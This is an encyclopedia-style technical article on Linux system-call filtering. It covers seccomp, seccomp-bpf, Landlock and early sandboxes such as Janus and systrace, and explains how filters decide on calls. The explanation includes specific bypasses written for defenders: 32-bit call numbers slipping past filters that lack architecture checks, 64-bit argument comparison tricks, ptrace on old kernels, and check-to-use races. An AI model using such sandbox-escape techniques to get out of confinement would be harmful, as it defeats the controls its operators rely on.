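# System-call filtering and process sandboxing with allowlists

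## System calls and the case for permitting only what is needed

System-call filtering is a computer security technique that restricts which services a program may request from the operating system. The operating system checks each request against a list, then permits or refuses it. Web browsers apply filtering to the code that draws web pages, container systems apply it to the programs that share a server, and some tools that let AI agents run code apply it to that code. Filtering is usually one part of a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions that limits the harm a program can do if it is hostile or an attacker takes control of it.

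A *process* is a running program with its own area of memory. The processor stops it from accessing other processes' memory or controlling the disk or network card directly. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, runs with full privilege and controls memory, files, devices and processes. To use anything outside its own memory, a process has to make a *system call*, a numbered request to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data.

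### One file read, step by step

Someone writing a program to read a text file on an ordinary 64-bit PC rarely writes the system calls by hand. According to the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)*, programs normally make them through wrapper functions in the C library, a collection of standard routines that most Linux programs load. The wrapper copies the call's number and arguments into registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. It then executes an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel looks up the number in a table and runs the corresponding function.

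Chromium's *Linux System Call Table*, a reference sheet from the project behind Google Chrome, lists the numbers and registers. For the text file they work out as follows:

| Call | Number (register rax) | First argument (rdi) | Second argument (rsi) | Third argument (rdx) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | memory address of the file's name | flags, such as "read only" | permissions, if the call creates a file | a file descriptor, say 3 |
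| read | 0 | 3 | memory address of an empty buffer | most bytes to read, say 4,096 | number of bytes read |
| close | 3 | 3 | none | none | 0 |

On "open", the kernel follows the path through the directories, checks that the user may read the file, and returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file from then on. On "read", it checks the descriptor and fetches the data, from disk if there is no copy in memory, while the process sleeps. It copies the bytes into the buffer and leaves the count in rax. The processor then drops back to unprivileged mode and the program carries on at its next instruction. If something goes wrong the kernel returns a negative error number, which the wrapper converts into the error code that the programmer sees. (Current C libraries usually issue "openat", a later variant of "open" that takes a starting directory as an extra argument. The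 existence of such variants matters below.)

Linux 7.0 has roughly 370 working system calls on 64-bit PCs. In March 2026, *Update architectures syscalls identifiers*, a patch to the Linux Test Project's suite of kernel tests, listed the newest two as numbers 470 and 471. The numbers run higher than the count because the numbering skips a long stretch and keeps entries for calls that no longer work.

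A simple program needs very few system calls. The tool strace prints every system call a program makes, and on a typical Linux installation it shows about twenty different calls for "cat", the command that copies a file to the screen. Most of the twenty load libraries and set up memory before "cat" starts its own work. An attacker who takes control of "cat" can nevertheless make any of the kernel's 370 system calls. Larger programs use more calls than "cat", but *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, notes that many of the calls open to a process go unused for its entire lifetime.

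### Two purposes of filtering

One purpose of restricting system calls is to contain a hijacked program. Programs that interpret data from untrusted sources, such as document viewers and web browsers, contain bugs, and a malformed file can exploit a bug to run an attacker's instructions inside the viewer. Those instructions can do anything the viewer is allowed to do. But only system calls can make persistent changes to a system, and *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) bases its design on this. If the viewer isn't allowed to open the user's private files, start other programs or connect to the network, the attacker's instructions can't do so either.

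The other purpose is to protect the kernel, a very large program, from its own flaws. Suppose the code behind an obscure call, such as one that manages encryption keys, mishandles a strange argument. A containment policy would have no reason to forbid the call, because it is harmless when it works as designed. But an attacker who can trigger the flaw may take over the kernel, and with it the whole machine, including the mechanism that enforces the sandbox. The kernel code that a program can cause to run is that program's *kernel attack surface*. Refusing a call removes the code behind it from that surface, along with any undiscovered flaws in that code.

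These purposes can lead to different decisions about the same call. Janus, a sandbox designed by Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, always permitted "read" and "write". *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (1996) explains that these calls are useful only on a descriptor that the program obtained from a call like "open", so checking "open" is enough. This reasoning is sound for containment, but it protects the kernel much less, because the kernel code that runs on a "read" differs depending on whether the descriptor stands for a disk file, a network connection or a hardware device. Janus also refused "mount", which attaches a filesystem, although the kernel would have rejected an ordinary user's request anyway. Refusing "mount" adds almost nothing to containment, but it prevents the program from reaching the kernel code that handles the call.

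Containing a program and shrinking the attack surface also require different information. Containment often depends on a call's arguments, since opening a font file and opening a private key use the same call with different file names. A filter meant to shrink the attack surface can achieve much of that using only the call's number. Linux's built-in filtering was designed mainly to shrink the attack surface, and the Linux kernel documentation says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes, and leaves decisions about who may reach which data to other mechanisms.

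Some of those other mechanisms limit what a process can see. The oldest is chroot, a call that makes a chosen directory appear to a process as the top of the whole file tree, so the process cannot name files outside it. Linux namespaces extend this idea by giving a process its own restricted view of files, other processes, users or the network. For example, a process in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside. Kernel developers are still adding to namespaces. In 2026, LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, reported new options that start a process with only an empty filesystem. Neither chroot nor a namespace removes any system calls. A process with an empty view of the file tree can still call "open", and the kernel still runs the code that looks up the name. Sandbox builders therefore tend to use namespaces and filters together.

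### When the kernel gains a new call

A system-call filter can use an *allowlist*, which permits only the calls listed, or a *blocklist*, which permits every call except those listed. If a kernel has 370 calls, an allowlist of 50 has the same effect as a blocklist of the other 320. But if a later version of the kernel adds a call, the allowlist refuses it and the blocklist permits it.

The set of Linux system calls changes often. The Linux kernel stable tree's *syscall_64.tbl*, the file that assigns call numbers on 64-bit PCs, gained 31 calls from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025, including one in 2022 and eleven in 2023. Linux 6.19 added "listns", which lists the namespaces on a system, according to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026). No blocklist from 2024 names "listns", so a machine that moves to the new kernel and keeps its old blocklist makes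 the call available to every program under the filter, without anyone deciding to allow it. An allowlist of the same age refuses the call until someone adds it.

The gap can also undo a deliberate refusal. Linux lets programs attach extra labels to files, some of which carry security information, and for years three calls could set them: "setxattr", "lsetxattr" and "fsetxattr". The Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/arch/x86/entry/syscalls, branch v7.0.12* records that Christian Göttsche added four related calls in November 2024, one of which, "setxattrat", sets the same labels. A blocklist written before then might name all three older calls, but it would let "setxattrat" through. The ordinary permission checks on files would still apply, but the filter would no longer stop programs from setting the labels.

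The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, which documents the kernel's filtering call, strongly recommends allowlists for this reason and one other. The same value can often be written in different forms, so a filter that blocks only one form will miss the others. An allowlist refuses any form it does not include.

Allowlists can break working programs. When a C library update switches a wrapper to a newer call, an unchanged program starts making calls that its list does not contain, and it may fail. Such a failure is noticeable, whereas an outdated blocklist produces no error message, and an attacker may be the first to discover the gap. An allowlist also doesn't block every new feature, because existing calls gain new options. The empty-filesystem options that LWN reported belong partly to "unshare", a call that has existed since 2006. A list that permits "unshare" without checking its arguments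 also permits the new option.

### Janus, systrace and strict seccomp

Goldberg and his colleagues at Berkeley built Janus to confine the helper programs that early web browsers used to open downloaded documents and films. Many of these helpers were large and did little to guard against malicious files. Ghostscript, which displayed PostScript documents, had more than 60,000 lines of code and implemented a full programming language with access to the user's files. Rewriting every helper was impractical, and changing the kernel was risky and required an administrator's cooperation. Janus instead ran as an ordinary process beside the helper. It used a debugging facility of the Solaris operating system to stop the helper at each system call that Janus had to allow or deny.

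Janus's configuration file loaded small policy modules, each of which could allow or deny certain system calls. The line "path allow read,write /tmp/*", for example, allowed reading and writing in the directory for temporary files. If several modules returned decisions on the same call, the last one usually prevailed. Janus worked as an allowlist, denying any call that no module allowed. The whole program was about 2,100 lines long. Goldberg and colleagues timed Ghostscript and a film player with and without Janus and found no significant slowdown, largely because it let "read" and "write" calls through without stopping them.

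The prototype had problems that later sandboxes also faced. Solaris could report a refused call only as an interrupted one, and some programs retry interrupted calls, so Janus killed a program after refusing the same call 100 times in a row. Every viewer also needed a window, but the display system of the day gave each connected program full access to all other programs' windows. Allowing this connection would have undone much of the confinement, so the team put a second display server between the viewers and the main display. They hoped to confine whole browsers, but a browser legitimately needs settings files, caches and wide network access, and they expected the network access to be the hardest part.

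Niels Provos, then at the University of Michigan, described systrace in 2003. Part of it ran in the kernel, where it immediately handled calls that the policy always permitted or always refused, and passed the rest to a separate program that checked their arguments. If that program crashed, the kernel killed every process it was monitoring, so none could continue unfiltered. Provos gives part of a policy for a name server, the program that translates internet names into addresses. The server may accept connections, but it may listen only on port 53, which is reserved for that service, and may change directory only to "/" or "/namedb". He defined a good policy as one that permits only the actions an application needs for its intended function and denies everything else. Because writing such a policy by hand is hard, systrace could draft one by recording a trial run, and could ask the user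 about anything the trial had missed.

Systrace also had to guard against check-to-use races, in which a program changes a call's arguments after the check but before the kernel uses them. OpenBSD and NetBSD both adopted Systrace and later dropped it. NetBSD removed it in 2007 because of unfixed implementation problems.

In 2005, Linux took a much simpler approach. Kernel developer Andrea Arcangeli wrote seccomp, short for "secure computing", so that owners of idle computers could rent them out for strangers' calculations. A process that enters its strict mode cannot leave and may make only four system calls: "read", "write", "_exit" to stop, and "sigreturn" to resume after handling a signal. The kernel kills any thread that makes any other system call. Strict mode needs no written policy and does not inspect arguments. The process can still use descriptors it already holds, so a trusted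 program opens a channel beforehand, through which the untrusted calculation reads its input and returns its answer. The Linux man-pages still recommend the mode for number-crunching programs that run untrusted code.

Few other programs could use strict mode. A process in strict mode cannot open a file, start a thread or make a network connection. It also cannot obtain more memory, so it has to reserve all it will need in advance. The C library normally ends a program with "exit_group", which stops all its threads at once, but strict mode permits only the older call that stops one. If "cat" entered strict mode with its file already open and its memory in place, it could copy the file to the screen, but the kernel would kill it when it tried to exit. In February 2009 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, doubted that anyone was using seccomp. Most programs needed a few dozen calls rather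 than the four that strict mode permits, and the set differed from program to program. In 2012 seccomp-bpf made it possible to permit a different set for each program by letting a process install its own filter.

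## How a seccomp-bpf filter decides on each call

A seccomp-bpf filter is a short program that a process hands to the kernel. From then on, the kernel runs the filter on each system call the process makes, before doing any of the requested work. The filter's return value determines whether the kernel carries out the call, refuses it or kills the process. The process cannot remove the filter once it is installed.

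### Will Drewry's 2012 design

Will Drewry, a Google engineer working on Chromium OS, first tried to build system-call filters on Ftrace, the kernel's tracing system, which already had a small language for selecting events. Ingo Molnar, a senior kernel developer, had suggested the idea, and LWN quoted him as "thoroughly impressed" by the result. Drewry still dropped the approach. People mainly use tracing tools to study a whole machine, and making the tools efficient for a single thread would have slowed that use. Most of the events Ftrace could report were not guaranteed to stay the same between kernel versions. Its language also allowed text matching, so a user could write a rule that blocked a call by file name, which would be open to the check-to-use races that systrace also had to guard against.

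Drewry (2012), in *dynamic seccomp policies (using BPF filters)*, gave these reasons and proposed the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) instead. Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson had described BPF in 1992 as a way to capture network traffic. A program gives the kernel a list of simple instructions, which the kernel runs on each packet to decide whether to keep it. Linux already accepted such filters from ordinary programs, and kernel developers had spent years making them fast. Drewry ran the same kind of filter on a description of a system call. Linux now also has eBPF, a much more powerful successor, but seccomp filters still use the original instruction set, now called classic BPF.

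Drewry said he wanted to reduce the kernel attack surface, and he named several projects that wanted this, including the remote-login program OpenSSH, the container system LXC and the Chromium browser. His January draft gave the filter the processor's raw registers, whose layout varies by processor type. The version Linux adopted gives it a fixed structure instead. According to the Linux man-pages, filtering has worked on PCs since Linux 3.5, released in July 2012, and on 64-bit ARM processors since 3.19.

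### Giving up new privileges

Before it installs a filter, an ordinary process has to set a flag called no_new_privs on itself. Unix systems let an administrator mark a program as "set-user-ID", so that it runs with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever starts it. The command for changing a password works this way because it has to edit a file that belongs to the administrator. Once a process has set no_new_privs, the kernel ignores this mark on any program the process starts. The process cannot unset the flag, and its child processes inherit it.

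Without the no_new_privs requirement, an attacker could use a filter against privileged programs, as the Linux man-pages describe. Many set-user-ID programs do one privileged task and then call "setuid" to return to the user's own identity. An attacker could install a filter that skips "setuid" and returns 0, the code for success, and then start one of these programs. The call would appear to succeed, but the program would continue with full privileges, and the attacker might be able to make it do damage. With no_new_privs set, the program never receives the extra privileges.

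The flag came from a separate patch by Andy Lutomirski, and Drewry's patch *seccomp_filters* (2012) depended on it. A process with broad administrative rights in its namespace (CAP_SYS_ADMIN) can install a filter without setting the flag. Any other process that tries this gets an error.

### What the kernel checks at installation

The process then passes its filter to the kernel through the "seccomp" system call or the older "prctl". A classic BPF program works on one 32-bit value at a time, held in a slot called the accumulator. It can load a value, do arithmetic on it, compare it with a constant, jump forward and return a result. Because it cannot jump backward, it has no loops and always finishes.

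*linux/kernel/seccomp.c* (Arcangeli and Drewry), the source file that implements seccomp, lists the instructions a filter may contain. The kernel rejects a filter that contains any other instruction or tries to load data from outside the description of the call. No permitted instruction reads the process's memory, so a filter cannot look at a file name, and changes to that memory between the check and the use cannot affect the verdict. A filter can hold at most 4,096 instructions.

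### What a filter receives and returns

For each call the kernel fills in a structure of 64 bytes named seccomp_data:

| Field | Position (bytes) | Content |
|---|---|---|
| nr | 0–3 | number of the system call |
| arch | 4–7 | code for the architecture, meaning the calling convention in use |
| instruction_pointer | 8–15 | address of the instruction that made the call |
| args | 16–63 | six argument values of 8 bytes each |

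Most filters use only the first two fields, the system call number and the architecture. A filter can also check the instruction pointer to see which part of a program made the call, but the Linux man-pages advise that such a filter also restrict "mmap" and "mprotect", because a program that can rearrange its own memory can defeat the check.

When a system call takes a 32-bit argument, the kernel ignores the upper half of the register, but the filter receives all 64 bits. A program can get past a filter that blocks the value 5 by comparing both halves. The program puts 5 in the lower half and a nonzero number in the upper half. The comparison fails, the filter permits the call, and the kernel reads the argument as 5.

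The filter returns a 32-bit number. Its upper half holds one of eight verdicts, and its lower half can carry a small piece of data, such as an error code. In order of precedence, the verdicts are:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | ends the whole process without executing the call |
| KILL_THREAD | ends only the thread that made the call |
| TRAP | skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
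| ERRNO | skips the call and returns an error code that the filter chose |
| USER_NOTIF | passes the call to a supervising process, which decides what to do |
| TRACE | notifies an attached debugger, or fails the call if there is none |
| LOG | writes a log entry and executes the call |
| ALLOW | executes the call |

KILL_THREAD is older than KILL_PROCESS, which arrived with Linux 4.14. KILL_THREAD is a poor choice for a multithreaded program, since the surviving threads may wait forever for the dead one or work on data it left half-changed. TRAP lets a program report the refused call, or emulate it and continue. LOG helps developers find out which calls a program needs before they refuse any. If a filter returns an action the kernel doesn't recognise, current kernels kill the process.

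### A filter for five calls

Suppose a program decodes images on a 64-bit PC. It opens its input and output, reserves its memory and then installs a filter that permits only "read", "write", "munmap" (which gives memory back), "rt_sigreturn" (which resumes the program after a signal) and "exit_group". The list resembles that of strict seccomp, but "exit_group" lets the C library end the program normally. TOMOYO Linux's *Linux/arch/x86/entry/syscalls/syscall_64.tbl*, a browsable copy of the kernel's call table, gives their numbers as 0, 1, 11, 15 and 231. The code for the 64-bit PC architecture is C000003E in hexadecimal. The filter needs ten instructions:

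| Step | Instruction | If equal | If not equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | load arch | | |
| 1 | compare with C000003E | go to 2 | go to 8 |
| 2 | load nr | | |
| 3 | compare with 0 (read) | go to 9 | go to 4 |
| 4 | compare with 1 (write) | go to 9 | go to 5 |
| 5 | compare with 11 (munmap) | go to 9 | go to 6 |
| 6 | compare with 15 (rt_sigreturn) | go to 9 | go to 7 |
| 7 | compare with 231 (exit_group) | go to 9 | go to 8 |
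| 8 | return KILL_PROCESS | | |
| 9 | return ALLOW | | |

When the decoder asks to read 4,096 bytes from its input, the kernel sets nr to 0 and arch to C000003E. Step 1 matches the expected architecture, step 2 loads nr, and step 3 matches the 0 and jumps to step 9. The filter runs five instructions (steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9), and the kernel then performs the read.

Now suppose a malformed image lets an attacker take over the decoder, and the attacker's code tries to open the user's private key with "openat", number 257. The architecture is still correct, so the filter continues to step 3, but 257 matches nothing in steps 3 through 7 and the filter reaches step 8. The kernel kills the process before running any of the code for "openat", so it never looks up the file name. The kernel then reports to the parent process that its child was killed by SIGSYS, the signal for a forbidden system call.

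Few developers write these instructions by hand. The Linux man-pages suggest a library, libseccomp, that generates them. The developer sets a default verdict with "seccomp_init", adds each permitted call by name with "seccomp_rule_add", and installs the result with "seccomp_load". The image decoder's filter would take seven such calls. The library looks up the system-call numbers and adds the architecture check, but the developer still has to name the right system calls. C library functions often use system calls with different names. For example, the function "fork" makes the system call "clone".

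A program can also work under a filter on one computer and fail on another. Linux places a small piece of kernel-supplied code, the vDSO, in every process so that frequent requests, such as reading the clock, need no system call and therefore bypass the filter. On a machine with a different hardware clock, the vDSO may fall back on a real system call, which the filter will refuse if the call is not on its allowlist. The Linux kernel documentation recommends testing PC programs with a clock that forces the real call.

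### The same number under another convention

Steps 0 and 1 are needed even on a 64-bit PC because most 64-bit Linux systems can also run 32-bit programs, which enter the kernel differently and use different system-call numbers. A 64-bit process can use the 32-bit convention too. For example, number 11 is "munmap" in the 64-bit table but "execve", which replaces the running program with another, in the 32-bit table.

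If the developer leaves out the architecture check, an attacker inside the decoder can make 32-bit call number 11. The filter loads the 11, matches it at step 5 and returns ALLOW, and the kernel starts a program of the attacker's choosing. That program runs under the same filter, so it is limited to the same five numbers. But number 15 also changes meaning in a 32-bit call, from "rt_sigreturn" to "chmod", which changes a file's permissions. A process that was supposed to have no access to files by name could then give everyone else on the machine access to the user's private files. With the check in place, step 1 sends a 32-bit call straight to step 8 because its architecture code is different.

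According to the Linux kernel documentation, the biggest pitfall in writing filters is checking a call's number without checking its architecture. Seccomp's developers made a similar mistake in strict mode, which until 2009 could confuse 32-bit and 64-bit call numbers on 64-bit PCs.

The architecture code does not distinguish ordinary 64-bit calls from x32 calls. x32 is a third convention on PCs, for programs that use 64-bit registers but 32-bit addresses. Both kinds of call have the code C000003E, and x32 differs only in setting one high bit in the call number. A blocklist that contains only the ordinary numbers will miss the x32 versions. The decoder's allowlist refuses them without any extra instruction, because none of the five numbers on it has that bit set.

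### Children, threads and stacked filters

If a filter permits a process to create children, each child starts with its parent's filters. Filters also remain in force across "execve", so a process cannot escape them by starting another program. Container systems depend on this, since a launcher installs the filter and then starts the application, which needs no changes. By default, a filter covers only the thread that installs it and whatever that thread creates later. A flag applies the filter to every thread in the process, but the installation fails if any other thread has already installed a different filter of its own.

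A process can add more filters if its existing ones permit "seccomp" or "prctl". The kernel then runs all of them on each call, newest first, and applies the verdict with the highest precedence. For example, ERRNO overrides ALLOW, so the call fails with an error, and KILL_PROCESS overrides both, so the kernel kills the process. Verdicts with higher precedence have lower numbers, so the kernel only has to keep the lowest one.

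Filters can therefore only become stricter. ALLOW has the lowest precedence, so adding a filter that allows every call changes nothing. The kernel also has no operation for editing or detaching a filter. In the source, Arcangeli and Drewry arrange filters as a tree in which parent and child processes share older filters and each can add its own. According to the comments, a filter must not change once it is attached, and a process leaves the tree only when it exits. An attacker who takes over the image decoder cannot add a filter, because the decoder's allowlist contains neither "seccomp" nor "prctl". The filters on one thread can hold at most 32,768 instructions in total, counting four extra for each filter already in place.

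The system call "ptrace" lets one process pause another, read and write its memory, and change the system calls it makes. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel didn't run the filters again after notifying a debugger of a call, so a sandboxed process with access to "ptrace" could attach to another process as its debugger and replace a call that had passed the filter with a forbidden one. Current kernels run the filters again on the changed call. The Linux kernel documentation still contains a warning about this bypass, but the Linux man-pages limit it to older kernels.

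Two risks remain. If the second check returns TRACE again, the kernel executes the call, so a filter that returns TRACE depends on the debugger's checks being correct. The kernel applies the filters of the process that makes a call, so if a sandboxed process can attach to an unfiltered one, it can direct that process to make calls forbidden to the first. The kernel has other restrictions on which processes may debug others, but they don't always stop a program from debugging another that belongs to the same user.

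### What filtering costs

A filter adds work to every system call. Long allowlists add more, because many filters compare the call's number with one entry after another, as the decoder's does. YiFei Zhu of the University of Illinois and Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, reduced this overhead by having the kernel record which calls a filter always permits.

When a process installs a filter, the kernel now simulates the filter once for each call number on each architecture. If the filter reaches ALLOW after reading only the number and the architecture, the call's arguments can't affect the result, so the kernel records the call in a table with one bit per call. When the process later makes a call, the kernel checks its bit and skips the filters if the bit is set. With stacked filters, a bit stays set only if every filter always allows the call. All five of the decoder's calls qualify, so on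 a current kernel the trace of "read" described above happens only once, at installation. The kernel doesn't cache refusals; Zhu thought doing so wasn't worth the complexity.

Zhu (2020), in *seccomp*, timed "getpid", a call that does almost nothing except return the process's own number, over 200 million repetitions:

| Filters on the process | Time per call |
|---|---|
| none | 646 nanoseconds |
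| one, verdict remembered | 675 nanoseconds |
| two, verdict remembered | 675 nanoseconds |
| three, all run every time | 732 nanoseconds |
| four, all run every time | 752 nanoseconds |

Zhu estimated that entering seccomp takes a fixed 29 nanoseconds and that each filter that runs adds about 20. With one filter, seccomp would therefore add about 49 nanoseconds to a call, or 29 if the table lets the kernel skip the filter. The saving grows with the number and length of the filters. Most calls benefit in practice, since common filters decide mainly by system-call number. Zhu listed the table's contents under the default filter of Docker, a widely used container system. The kernel could skip the filter for "read", "write", "open" and "close", but had to run it for "personality", which Docker permits only with certain arguments.

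Larger programs spend most of their time on other work, so the difference can disappear. Zhu (2020), in *seccomp/cache*, compiled a Linux kernel inside Docker, which took 20 minutes 45 seconds with seccomp alone, 20 minutes 42 seconds with seccomp and the table, and about 18 minutes 16 seconds without seccomp. Running the filters explains little of the gap between using seccomp and not using it, because that gap shrank to about a second when Zhu switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws such as Spectre. At the time, installing a filter also turned on some of those protections for the process, and they slow down ordinary computation as well as system calls. Kernel developers changed this default on PCs in 2021, so installing a filter there no longer turns them on automatically.

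The code that builds the table also contains an exception to filtering. Since Linux 6.11, one of the kernel's tracing features has inserted a system call named "uretprobe" into the program being traced. Docker's allowlist didn't include the new call, so programs in Docker crashed when traced. Birger, in *seccomp*, argued that it made little sense to require every application to list a call that its own code never makes. Since early 2025 the kernel has allowed "uretprobe" regardless of the filter. Olsa (2025), in *seccomp*, extended the exception to a related call, "uprobe", that August. Both exceptions apply on 64-bit PCs, including in strict mode, which now permits more than its original four calls there.

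### Why a filter is not a sandbox

The Linux kernel documentation warns that the flexibility of filters could lead people to mistake them for a more complete sandbox. The image decoder's filter, for example, permits "read" and "write" on anything the process already has open. If the program opened a private file and a network connection before installing the filter, an attacker who takes over the program can copy the file to the network using only permitted calls. The filter receives descriptor numbers such as 3 and 4, and it can't determine from them which is the file and which is the connection.

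A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls. Each run receives only the seccomp_data structure for the current call, so a developer cannot express the rule "no network traffic after reading a private file". Such rules need other mechanisms, such as Linux security modules, which are parts of the kernel that can check access to particular files and other objects. A filter does not limit how much processor time a process uses, either. If a program is stuck in an endless loop that makes no system calls, its filter never runs, and a separate limit has to stop it.

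## What a system-call filter cannot see

When a document viewer calls "openat", a seccomp filter can't distinguish a request for a font from an attacker's request for the user's private key. The filter receives the memory address of the file name, not the name itself. The program can later write a different name at the same address, so a rule about the address wouldn't control which file is opened. The filter can check the flags, which "openat" passes as a plain number, so it can limit the viewer to opening files for reading, but it can't limit the viewer to the fonts directory.

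The same problem affects every argument a program passes by address. "connect", which starts a network connection, takes its destination from memory, so a filter can't permit one server and refuse another. Some newer calls read even their flags from a structure in memory. Examples are "openat2", a later form of "openat", and "clone3", which creates processes and can place them in new namespaces. A filter has to permit or refuse these calls as a whole.

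### Why a filter may not read the name

If filters could follow a memory address to the data stored there, they would be exposed to time-of-check to time-of-use races, which the Linux kernel documentation describes as common in earlier tools that intercepted system calls. When a call arrives, the kernel immediately copies the registers into its own memory, where the program can't change them. But it leaves file names and network addresses in the program's memory until the code for that call needs them, so the program could change a file name after the filter checks it and before the kernel reads it.

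Tal Garfinkel of Stanford ran into this while working on a later version of Janus for Linux. A kernel module paused sensitive calls, and an ordinary process approved or refused them. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, described how a program with two threads could defeat such a check. Applied to the document viewer, the race goes like this:

1. One thread asks to open a file, and the memory holds the name of a permitted font.
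2. Janus pauses that thread, reads the name and approves the call.
3. The other thread, which is still running, writes the name of the private key into the same memory.
4. The kernel resumes the call, copies the name and opens the private key.

Two processes can produce the same race if they share memory, or if one can write to the other's memory through a debugging interface.

Janus addressed this by copying names and network addresses into kernel memory as soon as it paused a call, and making the kernel use that copy. This took about a quarter of the module's code, which had fewer than 2,000 lines in total. But the same name can still lead to different files. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another file, and a second process can change where it leads after the check. A process can also rename a directory, so that a relative path such as "../../notes" leads somewhere else.

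Garfinkel went through three attempts to stop the link race by forbidding operations:

- Janus could refuse to create links to restricted files, but a program could use links that already existed or that other processes had made.
- If Janus refused to create or rename any link, a program could instead rename a directory above an existing link.
- Janus could refuse to open links and add a flag that makes the kernel refuse them too, but the flag tests only the last part of a path, and any directory before it may also be a link.

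He concluded that no general solution seemed possible by forbidding operations alone.

Janus also kept its own copy of some kernel state, and that copy could be wrong. To enforce a rule about network ports, it recorded the type of each socket (a connection endpoint) when a program created it. The programmers forgot that `dup2` can make an existing descriptor number refer to a different socket. They were experienced Unix developers, and several other people read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Querying the kernel directly fixed it. A thread could still replace a descriptor between the check and the use, and the Janus of 2003 did not support multithreaded programs.

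*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, by Robert Watson of Cambridge, showed that other tools had the same weakness by demonstrating attacks on systrace and two similar systems, GSWTK and CerbNG. In a summary for the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson called the race trivial to construct, even on a machine with one processor. The tools wrongly treated a system call as a single indivisible step. A check inside the kernel is still vulnerable if it runs before the call copies its arguments. Watson recommended security frameworks built into the kernel's own operations, such as Linux security modules.

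Seccomp filters avoid the race because they see only the copied registers, but rules about files or destinations then have to come from elsewhere.

### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux security module with which an unprivileged process can restrict its own access to files and network ports. It first appeared in Linux 5.13. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the current documentation by the module's author, gives the steps for setting it up. For the document viewer they would be:

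1. The viewer creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of access it wants to control, for example reading files, writing files and connecting to TCP ports.
2. It opens the fonts directory and adds a rule that permits reading anything beneath it. The rule refers to the directory through a file descriptor, so it applies to the directory itself and not to a name.
3. It sets no_new_privs and enforces the ruleset on itself. It can't remove the restrictions afterwards, and its children inherit them.

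When the viewer later calls "openat", the kernel copies the name, follows any links and finds the file. Landlock then checks whether a rule on that file or on a directory above it permits the access. If another thread swaps the name before the kernel copies it, the kernel finds a different file and Landlock checks that one. Landlock therefore checks the same file that the call would open.

A process can add more rulesets, up to a limit of 16 layers, and every layer must permit an access. Ordinary file permissions still apply.

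Landlock is an allowlist only for the kinds of access that the program lists in step 1. It leaves almost every other kind alone. Salaün chose this so that a kernel update could not make an existing sandbox stricter and break the program, which can happen with a seccomp allowlist. The price is that a program doesn't benefit from new kinds of restriction until its developer adds them. The documentation numbers Landlock's versions so that programs can find out what the running kernel supports:

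| Version | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | rules for reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | control over moving or linking files between directories |
| 3 | control over shortening files |
| 4 | rules for TCP ports |
| 5 | control over device-specific commands |
| 6 | limits on signals and some local sockets that reach outside the sandbox |
| 7 | settings for logging refusals |
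| 8 | enforcement on all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | control over local sockets that have a file name |
| 10 | rules for UDP ports |
| 11 | an option that sets no_new_privs as part of enforcing the ruleset |
| 12 | rules for namespaces and capabilities |

Salaün advises developers to use whatever the kernel offers, so the same program runs with weaker restrictions on an older kernel. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) introduced the UDP rules, so on kernels before 7.2 a program that has given up all TCP connections can still send data over UDP unless something else prevents it.

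Linux 7.3 brought Landlock version 11. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the kernel's release date as October 18, 2026. That month's documentation already covers version 12, but Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) does not list version 12's namespace and capability rules among the main changes for 7.3, so they are probably meant for a later kernel.

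Version 12 also helps reduce the kernel attack surface. Linux divides an administrator's powers into separate rights called capabilities. An ordinary process can create a user namespace without any capabilities, and it then holds all of them inside that namespace. With them, it can reach kernel code that was closed to it before, such as the code for creating other kinds of namespace. No_new_privs doesn't prevent this. With version 12, a program can give up the use of both namespaces and capabilities.

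Landlock has gaps that a seccomp filter can partly fill. It can't yet restrict "stat", which returns a file's size and dates, or "chmod" and "chown", which change a file's permissions and owner. A hijacked viewer under Landlock could make the user's private key readable to everyone on the machine, even though it can't read the key. A filter can refuse "chmod" and its variants by system-call number. Refusing "stat" is harder because many programs need it. Landlock's network rules cover port numbers but not addresses, so a program allowed to connect to port 443 can connect to that port on any machine. The viewer also keeps access to files it opened before enforcing the ruleset.

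Checks inside the kernel must also cover every route to an operation. TCP Fast Open lets a program start a connection and send its first data in one step. Landlock's rule for TCP connections did not cover it because that route lacked the check, not because of a race. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4* (2026) includes Matthieu Buffet's fix.

### Passing a call to a supervisor

A sandbox can also leave the decision to another process. If a filter returns USER_NOTIF, the kernel passes the call to a supervisor, which is usually the program that launched the sandbox. The kernel documentation gives container managers as an example, since they may want to intercept "mount" and change what it does. For the document viewer, the exchange works as follows:

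1. The viewer calls "openat", the filter returns USER_NOTIF, and the kernel suspends the calling thread.
2. The supervisor receives a message with an identifier for the request, the viewer's process number and the same structure that the filter received.
3. If it has sufficient privilege, the supervisor reads the file name from the viewer's memory, copies it into its own and makes a decision.
4. The supervisor replies with a result or an error code, which the kernel returns to the viewer. Alternatively, it can tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

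Letting the call continue reopens the race that Garfinkel described. The kernel executes the original "openat" and copies the name from the viewer's memory, not from the supervisor's copy, and another thread may have changed the name since the supervisor read it. Continuing therefore can't enforce a rule about file names by itself, but it is reasonable if the decision depended only on the register values or if another mechanism, such as Landlock, would block access to the forbidden file anyway.

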